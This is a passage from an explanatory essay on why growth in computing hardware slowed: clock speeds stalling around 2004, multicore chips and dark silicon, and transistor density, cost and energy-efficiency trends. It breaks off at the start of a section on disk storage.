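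A Japanese consortium continued the work until 1990 and built a working superconducting processor with 24,000 junctions, but no commercial line of computers followed. Josephson junctions later found uses in sensitive measuring instruments and quantum computers. De Liso and colleagues therefore prefer to call the technology a "false-failed innovation", one that engineers discard and later revive under different conditions. The term is fair, but the junctions never took over the job IBM had wanted them for.

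### Gallium arsenide and the moving target

Gallium arsenide looked like a less drastic change. It is a semiconductor like silicon and works at room temperature, and electrons move through it several times more easily. In 1965 Moore expected it to be important in microwave circuits but thought silicon would dominate elsewhere, because silicon was cheap and abundant and the industry knew how to work with it and its oxide. Heated silicon grows a thin, even layer of oxide that is an excellent insulator for a MOSFET's gate. Gallium arsenide forms no comparable layer, so engineers could not simply copy CMOS in it.

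The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used gallium arsenide in the Cray-3, which ran at nearly 500 megahertz. His company installed one machine in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995. By 1998 IBM was shipping silicon CMOS mainframes that ran at 500 megahertz.

A rival to silicon had to beat the silicon chips on sale when it was ready, not those on sale when work on it began. Etiemble concludes that a new technology needs to be at least ten times better to displace an established one. If silicon performance doubles every two years, a tenfold advantage disappears in 6.6 years and a hundredfold advantage in 13.3 years. IBM worked on Josephson circuits for 19 years, longer than either period.

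New computer designs faced the same problem. Brooks cites the Lisp Machine, built to run a programming language popular in AI research, and Japan's fifth-generation computer project. In each case, ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon overtook the specialized machines.

Rivals that fail while the old paradigm is still improving quickly are not necessarily bad technologies. But their failure leaves the eventual successor with little funding or experience when the old paradigm slows. The most likely successor is therefore one already used in a niche, as Kurzweil argued. CMOS, for example, was already used in memory chips and personal computers.

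### Predicting the end

Silicon outlived many forecasts of its limits. Etiemble quotes the chairman of the industry's roadmap committee as saying that the right improvements have always proved predictions of engineering limits wrong, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that no fundamental limits exist.

Some predictions of limits were correct. In 1975, Moore correctly predicted that growth would slow as the gains from clever circuit and device design ran out. Dennard and colleagues correctly identified both the wiring problem and the leakage that would stop voltages from falling. Forecasters who were right analysed what had produced the growth and asked how much more each source could contribute. Those who were wrong often mistook a current manufacturing difficulty for a law of nature, as did the engineers who laughed at a 20-nanometre insulator.

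### The industry roadmap

Shrinking a transistor requires new light sources, masks, chemicals and machines, usually from different companies. A supplier has no customers if it develops its part too early, and delays everyone else if it develops it too late. From the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association in the United States addressed this problem by publishing a roadmap, which later became international. Course slides from the University of Notre Dame describe it as a very large document that experts from companies, research laboratories and universities rewrote every three years, with updated tables in between. Critchlow notes that the 1997 edition projected supply voltages of about 1.2 volts and insulators 2 to 3 nanometres thick by 2003.

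Chip makers also coordinated less formally. Brooks describes how makers of memory chips moved together to each new generation, which quadrupled capacity, as in the step from 16,384 bits to 65,536. Every company knew when the market would expect the next step and what it would lose by being late. Computer designers could plan a product around chips that did not yet exist. The companies even reached a consensus on when to slow the schedule slightly.

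Etiemble calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason, but planning explains only part of the record. The trend was more than 25 years old when the first roadmap appeared, and a schedule alone could not have produced the improvements. The Japanese consortium that worked on superconducting computers had an explicit goal and generous funding but did not displace silicon. Silicon chipmakers could meet their schedule because shrinking a transistor improved its cost, speed and power use together, and because sales grew fast enough to pay for each new factory.

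Coordination weakens Moore's law as evidence for a general law of progress. The industry introduced more than a dozen generations of chips from 1965 to 2004, but they were not independent. They shared a physical scaling rule, a growing market and, in later years, a published plan, so they are closer to one long success than to a dozen separate cases of engineers overcoming an obstacle.

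## Clock speeds, which stopped rising around 2004

Until about 2004, a new computer ran old programs faster, largely because its processor had a faster clock. The clock is a regular electrical pulse that sets when the transistors on a chip switch, and a 3-gigahertz (GHz) processor receives three billion pulses a second. Critchlow estimated that clock speeds rose 3,000-fold in 25 years, which means they doubled every 2.2 years. In 2004 Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz. One of today's fastest desktop chips, which Intel released in 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts. If the old rate had continued, clock speeds would have passed 2,000 GHz by 2024.

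### Why the voltage stopped falling

A chip uses most of its power when its transistors switch, because each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. The power this takes is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Dennard's rules kept chips cool because the voltage fell each time the transistors shrank, and power depends on its square.

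If transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4 and the clock runs 1.4 times as fast at the same voltage, each transistor uses as much power as before, because capacitance falls by the same factor as frequency rises. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so power per unit of area doubles. (It would nearly triple, as in the earlier table, if the clock ran as fast as the transistors allowed.) After three of these doublings, a chip of the same size would give off eight times as much heat.

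Voltage stopped falling because of leakage, as Dennard's group had foreseen. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the chip slows down. But heat gives some electrons enough energy to leak through a transistor even when it is off. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.1 volts taken off the threshold. Thresholds had once been around 0.8 volts, where leakage was negligible. Lowering them to 0.4 volts would multiply leakage by 10,000. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, which Intel introduced in 2004, leakage was a significant part of total power, and voltages almost stopped falling.

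Processor designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than transistors were improving. They divided each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. The National Research Council measured the length of a cycle in gate delays, the time a basic circuit takes to switch. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays in the late 1980s but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004, and shortening it further brought little extra performance. The shorter steps and other design changes also used more energy. Built with the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would have been about six times as fast as its 1989 predecessor, the i486, but would have used 23 times the power.

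Both sources of faster clocks therefore ran out within a few years of each other. By then the most powerful chips used close to 130 watts, which the council gives as the limit for air cooling.

### Intel's forecasts and the cancelled chips

Intel knew about the heat problem. In February 2001 its technology chief warned of "fundamental power limitations" even if Moore's law held for another decade (Gelsinger 2001, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*). That November an Intel analyst told the Taipei Times (2001) that chips were heading for power densities like those of a nuclear reactor.

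Yet Intel went on forecasting much faster clocks. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* reported one forecast, which depended on the voltage continuing to fall. In December 2001 Intel was aiming for 20 to 25 GHz by 2007, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001). Three months later Intel's Gelsinger predicted in a speech that a typical desktop computer would run at 30 GHz by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). But in a Tokyo talk reported by IT World Canada, he predicted 15 GHz for the same year.

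Intel was counting on a new transistor design called TeraHertz, which it hoped would make chips ten times as fast without using more power. The forecasters had recognized the limit but expected a successor technology to arrive in time.

The first 90-nanometre Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, was supposed to reach 5 GHz. The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* (2004) reported on 7 May that Intel was about to cancel the next generation, the desktop chip Tejas and the server chip Jayhawk. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes the New York Times reporter John Markoff, who wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that the cancellations had nothing to do with engineering difficulties and that the company had found it could finish other products sooner. That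 is hard to believe, because later in 2004 Intel also cancelled a heavily promoted 4 GHz Pentium 4 and planned a 3.8 GHz model with more on-chip memory instead.

The other products were dual-core processors. A core is a complete processor, and a dual-core chip has two. Intel brought its dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, and began selling them in 2005. Researchers had been recommending chips with several cores since the mid-1990s, but the idea attracted little attention while single processors were improving by more than 50 percent a year.

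### What extra cores can do

Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power, because a slower processor can run at a somewhat lower voltage. If a designer cuts both frequency and voltage by 20 percent, the power equation gives 0.8³, or about half the original power. Two such cores together use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work.

Multiple cores can make better use of extra transistors. Intel engineers had a rule of thumb, Pollack's rule, that doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its performance by only about half. Using the extra transistors for a second core can double the output, but only if there is enough separate work for both cores.

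The computer designer Gene Amdahl had described the difficulty in 1967. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be divided among n cores and the rest cannot, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a job takes 100 minutes on one core and 90 percent of the work can be split among cores, 16 cores finish that part in 5.6 minutes. The other 10 minutes remain, so the whole job takes 15.6 minutes and runs 6.4 times as fast. Quadrupling the cores to 64 cuts the time only to 11.4 minutes, and no number of cores can cut it below 10.

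The law is less restrictive when the goal is to do more work in the same time, rather than to finish the same job sooner. John Gustafson pointed out in the 1980s that people with bigger computers often take on bigger problems. If the divisible part of the job grows 16-fold and the indivisible part stays the same, 16 cores can do 14.5 times as much work in the original 100 minutes.

### How fast single processors improved

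The standard record of processor speed comes from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, who track scores on standard test programs. The table combines the early rates in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the first chapter of their textbook, with their later figures. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, has also summarized some of these later figures.

| Period | Growth in performance (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) |
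|---|---|---|
| First 25 years of electronic computers | 25 | 3.1 |
| Late 1970s to 1986 | 35 | 2.3 |
| 1986–2003 | 52 | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | 12 | 6.1 |
| From 2015 | 3.5 | 20 |

The 52 percent rate that buyers had become used to was unusual. Growth between 2003 and 2011 was close to the rate in the first decades of electronic computing, so the plateau began in 2003 or 2004 compared with the 52 percent rate, but only around 2011 compared with the older one.

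Others found a sharper slowdown. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, quotes Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted growth of 19 percent a year after 2004 but put the actual figure nearer 5 percent. The measured slowdown depends partly on the test. Larger on-chip memories and better compilers, the programs that translate code for the processor, can raise test scores without a faster clock. Some compilers also spread a test meant for one core over several.

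In lecture slides from January 2026, Hennessy says processors "flatlined" around 2012. That is a slight exaggeration, since even growth of 3.5 percent a year compounds. If growth has stayed at that rate since 2015, the processors of 2026 run a single task about 12 times as fast as those of 2003. If growth had continued at 52 percent a year from 2003, they would be about 15,000 times as fast. Even if it had stayed at 12 percent a year from 2011 onwards, they would be only about 29 times as fast.

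In 2011, a National Research Council committee estimated that performance, measured by clock speed, had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would now only double each decade. It estimated that performance was a factor of 10 below the old trend in 2010 and would be a factor of 100 below it by 2020, though its growth rates imply a 2020 figure closer to 500. Even doubling each decade proved too optimistic, as top clock speeds rose by only about 60 percent in the 20 years after 2004.

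The committee saw no alternative to parallel computing, but it also saw no generally usable way to program parallel computers. Most developers had learned to write programs as a single sequence of steps. They could keep two or four cores busy by running separate programs on them, but few had split a single task across cores. Research on such problems often took a decade or more to produce results, and the results were already needed, so the committee considered the country "already a decade behind". It warned that growth in computing performance would end unless parallel programming spread.

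### Dark silicon

Multicore chips also had a power problem. Each new generation had room for twice as many cores, but because voltage stayed nearly fixed, the power per core no longer halved. The part of a chip that must stay switched off to keep power within limits is called dark silicon.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how large that part would become. They used data from 152 processors to work out how much area and power a core needs to reach a given speed, and applied the industry's forecasts for five future generations of transistors. They then searched for the arrangement of cores that would run a set of highly parallel programs fastest on a chip of fixed size and power.

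Even the best designs had to keep 21 percent of the chip switched off at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres. Five doublings would have made chips 32 times as fast, but the study found an average speedup of only 7.9. (The "24-fold gap" in its summary is the difference between these numbers, while their ratio is about four.) *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, a later version by Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, used less optimistic assumptions about transistors and put the speedup at 3.7, or 14 percent a year over a decade.

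Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) replied to the estimate the same year in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, disputing that future chips would have to keep a growing number of cores switched off.

Chipmakers have since found ways round part of the problem. Semiconductor Engineering reports that they can now build a processor from several smaller chips, each made with the process that suits it best, instead of switching off large parts of one large chip. The study also assumed fixed size and power, but chipmakers did not keep to either. A 192-core server processor that AMD released in 2024 can draw 500 watts, nearly four times the council's limit for air cooling. The study was right that power would restrict multicore chips, but customers with large data centres were willing to pay for more power and cooling.

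### A missing rescue or a change of measure

The speed at which processors finish a single sequential task is a counterexample to the claim that new paradigms always restore a stalled trend. It has not returned to its old growth rate in more than 20 years. Multicore processors arrived within about a year of the cancelled Pentium 4s, but they sped up work that could be split across cores, not individual sequential tasks.

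Researchers also proposed many new kinds of transistor. A National Research Council committee reviewed several and explained why most would not help. Transistors made from carbon nanotubes or graphene would still control current with an energy barrier, so heat would push electrons over it just as in silicon. The best of the new materials in one comparison offered about twice the performance for the same power. Devices based on other principles, such as quantum tunnelling or the spin of electrons, might avoid the limit, but the committee thought they would need at least a decade to reach mass production. Fifteen years later, mainstream processors still use silicon transistors with energy barriers.

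Those who think a new paradigm did rescue computing progress here can argue that buyers wanted chips that did more work, not higher clock speeds as such. Chips with many cores do far more work than the single-core chips of 2004.

But even total throughput, the amount of work a chip completes in a given time, has grown more slowly than the speed of single processors once did. Suppose a desktop chip has 16 cores, each 12 times as fast as a processor from 2003, and software keeps them all busy. Its throughput would be about 190 times that of the 2003 chip, which is a doubling every three years. Under the same generous assumption, AMD's 192-core chip would have about 2,300 times the throughput, a doubling every two years, but it costs far more and uses far more power than a desktop processor did in 2003. At the old rate, throughput would have grown by a factor of 15,000. General-purpose processors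 therefore had a partial change of measure, since growth continued for parallel work but at a slower rate.

Before the stall, Intel and its customers measured progress by clock speed. The forecasts were for 10, 20 and 30 GHz, and software companies were planning products that needed faster single processors. Switching the measure to throughput after 2004 makes the record look smoother than it seemed to anyone relying on those forecasts.

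Companies that run online services gained most from the new chips. They handle many separate requests at once, so a large number of slower cores can serve more users for less power than a few fast ones. Phones benefited for similar reasons, because their batteries and cases allow only a few watts. Some scientific work can also be split across many cores. *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* (Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues, 2025) singles out calculations on large, regular tables of numbers, although researchers often have to revise their methods and rewrite much of their code to use the hardware fully.

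People whose calculations involve long chains of dependent steps lost out. A scientist simulating how a protein folds can divide the atoms among many cores, but cannot calculate the second microsecond before the first. Owners of old software also lost out. For decades, their programs had run faster on each new computer without changes to the code. Now someone had to pay programmers to find the parts that could run in parallel, and those programmers had to understand the processor in more detail. An engineer at the chip company Rambus estimates in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* that it took about a generation of programmers to adapt.

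The plateau also helped the makers of specialized chips, including graphics processors. Before 2004, ordinary processors could overtake a specialized chip within a few years, as they had overtaken the Lisp Machine. Once ordinary processors were improving more slowly, a specialized chip could keep its lead long enough to repay the cost of designing it.

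## Transistor density, cost and energy use since 2004

Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors after clock speeds stalled. In 2004, Intel called its newest manufacturing process "90 nanometres" (nm). By November 2026, according to TechSpot's *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series* (2026), AMD was shipping server processors with up to 256 cores, made with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's "2 nm" process. The number of transistors that fit in a given area has grown far less than the roughly 2,000-fold increase these names imply, because the names stopped matching any dimension of the transistor long ago. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* puts the true size of a transistor on a 2 nm chip at about 45 nm.

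### New transistor designs

Intel's 90 nm process introduced strained silicon. Current in a transistor flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. In one type of transistor, Intel put silicon-germanium, whose atoms sit slightly further apart, at both ends of the channel. This squeezed the silicon in between and let charge move through it more easily. In the opposite type, Intel stretched the channel. Strain raised the current by roughly 10 to 20 percent at the same voltage. But too much strain causes defects in the crystal, and closely packed transistors leave little room for the material that creates the strain.

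By then the insulator under the gate was only about 1.2 nm thick, or roughly five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling straight through. The gate's hold on the channel depends on its capacitance:

C = κε₀A / t

Here A is the gate's area, t is the insulator's thickness, ε₀ is a physical constant and κ measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. κ is 3.9 for silicon dioxide and around 20 for hafnium-based insulators. A hafnium-based layer can therefore be about five times as thick with the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons get through it. Intel adopted this "high-k" insulator in 2007, along with metal gates, which work better with it than silicon ones. Leakage through the insulator fell more than tenfold.

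The new insulator did little to reduce the current leaking through the channel of a switched-off transistor. As channels became shorter, a gate flat on top lost control of the silicon furthest from it. In 2012 Intel began selling chips whose channels stood up as thin fins, with the gate wrapped over three sides. This improved the gate's control and reduced leakage, so the chips could run at a somewhat lower voltage.

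This improvement could happen only once. In older transistors, lowering the threshold voltage by about 0.1 volts raised leakage tenfold. For a conventional transistor at room temperature, that figure cannot fall below 0.06 volts, however good the gate, and fins already came close to that limit. Supply voltages have fallen from about 1.2 volts in 2004 to about 0.7 today, a drop that Dennard's rules would have achieved in fewer than two generations.

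Fins in turn became too thin to carry current well. Gate-all-around transistors replace each fin with a stack of flat sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung started making them in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025. Intel also moved the power supply wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. This requires grinding away most of the silicon behind the transistors, which used to spread their heat.

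Researchers had built early versions of these designs long before manufacturers needed them. Japanese companies demonstrated a transistor with a surrounding gate in 1988, 34 years before mass production, and a fin-like one in 1989, 23 years before. This partly supports Kurzweil's view that the next method is already in use before the old one fails, although these transistors were in laboratories rather than a market niche. Each design solved the problem that was blocking the next reduction in transistor size, but none brought back the steady fall in voltage.

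### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Manufacturers also needed a way to print finer patterns. The narrowest line that a single exposure can print in a dense pattern is

w = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25.

In the early 2000s the industry planned to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm. The lenses for 157 nm had to be made of calcium fluoride, which is hard to grow in large, flawless crystals and bends light differently depending on its polarisation. Intel dropped 157 nm from its plans in 2003. The industry instead took the simpler approach of putting water between the lens and the wafer, the disc of silicon on which chips are made. In water, 193 nm light has a wavelength of 134 nm, shorter than the 157 nm originally planned. The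 numerical aperture rose from about 0.93 to 1.35, and the theoretical resolution limit fell to 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

The intended successor was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At an aperture of 0.33, its theoretical limit is about 10 nm. Japanese researchers printed the first EUV patterns in 1986, and in 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium with American national laboratories to develop the method. They hoped to make chips with it by the mid-2000s.

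Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. For years the light was too dim to expose wafers at a useful speed. The Dutch company ASML solved the problem with money from its three largest customers. Samsung began production with EUV in late 2018, and TSMC reached high volume in 2019, well over a decade after the first target date.

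Manufacturers filled the gap by exposing a layer more than once, printing every second line and then the lines in between. They could also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two lines in its place. Repeating this process gave four. These methods produced patterns well below 36 nm without a new light source, but each layer needed more steps, more machine time and more precise alignment.

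Intel relied on these methods for its 10 nm process, which it hoped would fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as the previous generation. It had expected to launch the process around 2016, but shipped only a few chips in 2018 and reached volume production in 2019. TSMC had a similarly dense process in volume production in 2018, also without EUV. The industry as a whole therefore lost less time than Intel, and some of Intel's delay came from its ambitious design.

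The industry never adopted larger wafers, which would have reduced costs. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for wafers 450 millimetres across by 2012. These have 2.25 times the area of the 300-millimetre wafers in use since about 2000. But the companies that make factory equipment would have had to redesign nearly every machine and would then have sold fewer of them. One of them, ASML, suspended its work in 2013, and the programme ended a few years later. The change was physically possible, but none of the companies that would have had to pay for it expected to profit.

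### Four trends that separated

While Dennard's rules held, each reduction in transistor size put more transistors on a chip, packed them more densely, made each one cheaper and reduced the energy of each calculation. Since then, the four trends have slowed at different times and by different amounts.

| Quantity | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 2.1 years (1970–2009) | 2.4 years (2009–2026), but the difference may be chance |
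| Density of Intel's logic circuits | 2.0 years (2007–2014) | 3.5 years (2014–2019) |
| Transistors per dollar | roughly 2 to 3 years | disputed, possibly no growth |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1.6 years (mid-1940s to 2000) | 2.6 years (after 2000) |

The newest data on transistor counts come from a public database of general-purpose and graphics processors that MIT released in November 2026. It began about five years earlier, when the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and a colleague started collecting the characteristics of old processors for a client at Sony PlayStation (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). They later merged their work with that of Neil Thompson's group at MIT.

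In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Koomey plotted the average number of transistors on general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". But falling below that line does not by itself show a recent slowdown, because a steady doubling every 2.12 years would also end up about 2.7 times below it after 50 years.

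That is the rate in The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of a Wikipedia table and the source of the first row above. It found slower growth after 2009, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same, because the later doubling time could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.2 years, and the later chips include phone processors, graphics processors and multi-chip packages, which have little in common.

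Transistor counts have held up better than density partly because manufacturers can package more silicon into one product. Nvidia's recent data-centre processors, for example, join two chips, each close to the largest size that lithography machines can print (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The customer gets twice as many transistors, but has to pay for twice as much silicon and power both chips.

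Growth in density has slowed more clearly. Intel's figures show that the density of its logic circuits, which do the calculating, rose from 3.3 million transistors per square millimetre in 2007 to 37.5 million in 2014, and then to 100.8 million with the delayed 10 nm process. TSMC's figures for a typical mixture of circuits suggest an even sharper slowdown since. Density rose about 30 percent from its 5 nm process of 2020 to an improved 3 nm process, and about 15 percent more with the 2 nm process of late 2025. At that pace, density would take around nine years to double.

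On-chip memory is largely responsible. A processor keeps the data it uses most in static memory cells, each usually made of six transistors. Intel's smallest cells shrank from about 1 square micrometre in 2004 to 0.05 in 2014, halving in area every 2.3 years. TSMC's 5 nm process and the improved 3 nm process that followed both had cells of 0.021 square micrometres. The transistors in a cell must match closely or the cell loses its data, and random differences between transistors matter more as they get smaller. Smaller cells also used to be faster, but Splitting Infinity quotes the AI researcher Tim Dettmers as saying this is no longer true.

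If memory and logic each take up half of a chip, doubling the density of the logic alone shrinks the chip by only a quarter. Designers have responded by putting some of the memory on a separate chip, made with an older and cheaper process, and stacking it on or under the processor.

### The dispute over cost per transistor

Cost per transistor is the measure closest to Moore's original argument. For a working transistor it is

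cost = W / (D × Y)

where W is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon, D is the number of transistors on it and Y is the share of chips that work. Shrinking transistors makes them cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of processing, unless yields improve.

In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) argues that the cost per transistor is no longer falling, because more complex manufacturing is raising the cost per area faster than density is increasing. Hutcheson is an industry analyst who had defended Moore's law for more than 40 years. Other analysts had dated the change much earlier. The consultant Handel Jones argued in the early 2010s that costs would stop falling after the 28 nm generation, because later generations would need multiple exposures and more difficult designs.

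Intel disagreed, saying in the middle of that decade that its cost per transistor was still falling on trend. It was shrinking its circuits by more than usual in each generation to make up for more expensive wafers. The two sides were partly measuring different things. Intel reported its own manufacturing costs, while most chip designers pay a supplier's price, which includes the supplier's profit and depends on how much competition the supplier faces. Intel's argument also relied on its 10 nm process, which arrived about three years late.

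Recent prices support Hutcheson's view. According to press reports, TSMC charges up to 50 percent more for a 2 nm wafer than for a 3 nm one. With a density gain of 15 percent and the same yield, each transistor would cost a buyer up to about 30 percent more. Part of the increase may be profit, since TSMC has few rivals, and prices may fall as the process matures.

Computing can become cheaper even when transistors become more expensive, if designers use them better. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which customers rent machines over the internet. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Hutcheson declares the old Moore's law dead and proposes a new one, under which smaller transistors and better materials increase the value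 of chips instead of lowering their cost.

### Koomey's law

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a machine can do with a given amount of electricity doubles about every year and a half. Koomey (2011), in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, based it on data going back to 1946. Efficiency rose faster than average in the vacuum tube era and during the change to transistors, and more slowly while computers used separate transistors. He and his co-authors wrote that mobile devices would keep improving rapidly if the trends continued, and "we have every reason to believe that they will".

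The trend had already slowed about ten years before the 2011 study, but the study fitted a single line to six decades of data, which hid the change. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explains that the study did not look closely at the years after 2000. When he analysed the same data again, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, efficiency grows 14-fold in ten years, compared with 76-fold at the old rate.

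Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, attributes the change to the end of falling voltages. The power equation predicts this. When voltage fell with size, the energy needed to switch a transistor fell with the cube of its dimensions, but at a fixed voltage it falls only in proportion to them.

Some users were better off than the new rate suggests, because laptops and phones spend most of their time idle and engineers became much better at switching off parts that were not in use. "Efficiency's brief reprieve" (Koomey, 2015) projected that "typical-use" efficiency, which includes idle time, would improve faster than efficiency at full load between 2008 and 2020. Savings during idle time do not help data centres that run their processors hard around the clock.

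Specialised chips have matched the old rate of efficiency gains on one measure, but this seems to reflect a change in the calculations being measured rather than a rescue of the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the fastest Nvidia data-centre processors doubled their 16-bit calculations per watt every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025, almost exactly the rate of Koomey's law before 2000. But much of that gain came from using shorter, less precise numbers and from circuits that only multiply tables of numbers. For 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific calculations need, their figures show performance growing by 41 percent a year and power by 9 percent. This implies that efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years, the same as for ordinary processors since 2000, though the comparison is rough because the two series start in different years.

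How much further silicon can improve is uncertain. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 100 femtojoules per operation as the usual estimate of the minimum for present circuits, and says the best chips now use roughly a picojoule, about ten times as much. The physical limit is far lower. In 1961 Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat that erasing one bit must release, and today's chips are within a factor of a million of it, according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a news summary. A successor could therefore in principle use much less energy than silicon, but none is yet in mass production.

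### Researchers and factories

Keeping transistor counts growing has required ever more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the total research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. That number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly constant 35 percent a year. By this measure, each researcher in 2014 contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, a decline of almost 7 percent a year.

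The estimate probably overstates the decline, since some of that research went into lower power, better wiring and new features that a transistor count doesn't measure. But this work is unlikely to account for all of a factor of 18. The usual chart of Moore's law does not show this rising effort. If each further doubling needs more researchers than the last, the trend can continue only while sales grow fast enough to pay them.

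Factories have also become more expensive. In 2005 Intel announced a new one in Arizona for $3 billion, while TSMC's factory for 3 nm chips cost around $20 billion. About two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, compared with three today. Those three increasingly depend on customers for high-performance computing, which is largely AI and data centres. Hutcheson notes that this market provided 57 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

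### Plans for the next decade

Some researchers hope to replace the silicon in the channel with sheets of other semiconductors only a few atoms thick, which a gate can control more easily. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) compares the processors built this way with early silicon. The first, in 2017, had 115 transistors. The most recent have about as many as Intel's first commercial processor, released in 1971, and run about 100 times more slowly than their silicon counterparts. One built in 2025 had 5,931 transistors, while the largest silicon products have more than 200 billion, a difference of 25 doublings. Manufacturers would not have to repeat all of silicon's development if they could add the new materials to existing production lines, but nobody has yet done so at scale.

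According to Hennessy, the international roadmap, which gave the industry a shared schedule, ended about ten years ago because it had become too hard, and the time between generations is increasing.

The Belgian research centre imec, which develops manufacturing methods with the main chipmakers, still publishes a long-range plan. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that the plan extends to a "0.3 nm" generation in 2038. From the 0.7 nm generation onwards, imec expects manufacturers to be able to stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit on top of each other instead of placing them side by side. Arranging transistors more compactly would then increase density more than shrinking them would.

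The roadmap shows that engineers have specific ideas for another decade of work, but it is not evidence that those ideas will succeed or make transistors cheaper. The industry once planned to have EUV by the mid-2000s and 450-millimetre wafers by 2012. Imec's 2022 roadmap scheduled the 0.3 nm generation for 2034, four years earlier than its current roadmap does.

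## Disks, flash and memory chips, 1956 to 2026

Computer storage has had much longer delays than the four-year slip in imec's roadmap. A 2008 chart from the disk maker Seagate showed a new way of writing data taking over in 2009, but the company did not ship such drives in quantity until early 2025. By then flash memory chips had replaced disks in phones and most laptops, though large data centres still stored most of their data on disks.

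### How a hard disk stores a bit

A hard disk drive contains one or more spinning disks with a thin magnetic coating. The coating consists of separate grains about 8 nanometres across, each magnetised in one of two directions. One bit takes up a patch of roughly 20 to 30 grains. An electromagnet called the write head flies just above the surface and sets the direction of each patch, and a sensor beside it reads the direction back.

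A bit needs many grains because their irregular edges blur the boundary between one patch and the next. To fit more bits on a disk, engineers therefore have to shrink the grains, but heat can flip a grain that is too small. The average time before this happens is

t = t₀ × e^(KV / kT)

where V is the grain's volume, K measures how firmly the material holds its magnetism, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and t₀ is about a billionth of a second. If KV is 60 times kT, a grain keeps its direction for more than three billion years. Halving its volume reduces the ratio to 30 and the time to about three hours.

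A material with a higher K would keep the smaller grain stable, but the head would need a stronger field to write on it, and the metals used in heads limit the field's strength. Small grains, stable data and easy writing therefore conflict.

### From 2,000 bits per square inch to a trillion

The first disk drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2005 Seagate was shipping drives that stored 110 billion, according to *Kryder's Law*, a Scientific American profile of the company's technology chief, Mark Kryder. The title became the name for the observation that areal density, the number of bits per unit of disk surface, at least doubles every two years.

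| Period | Main change | Growth in areal density (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
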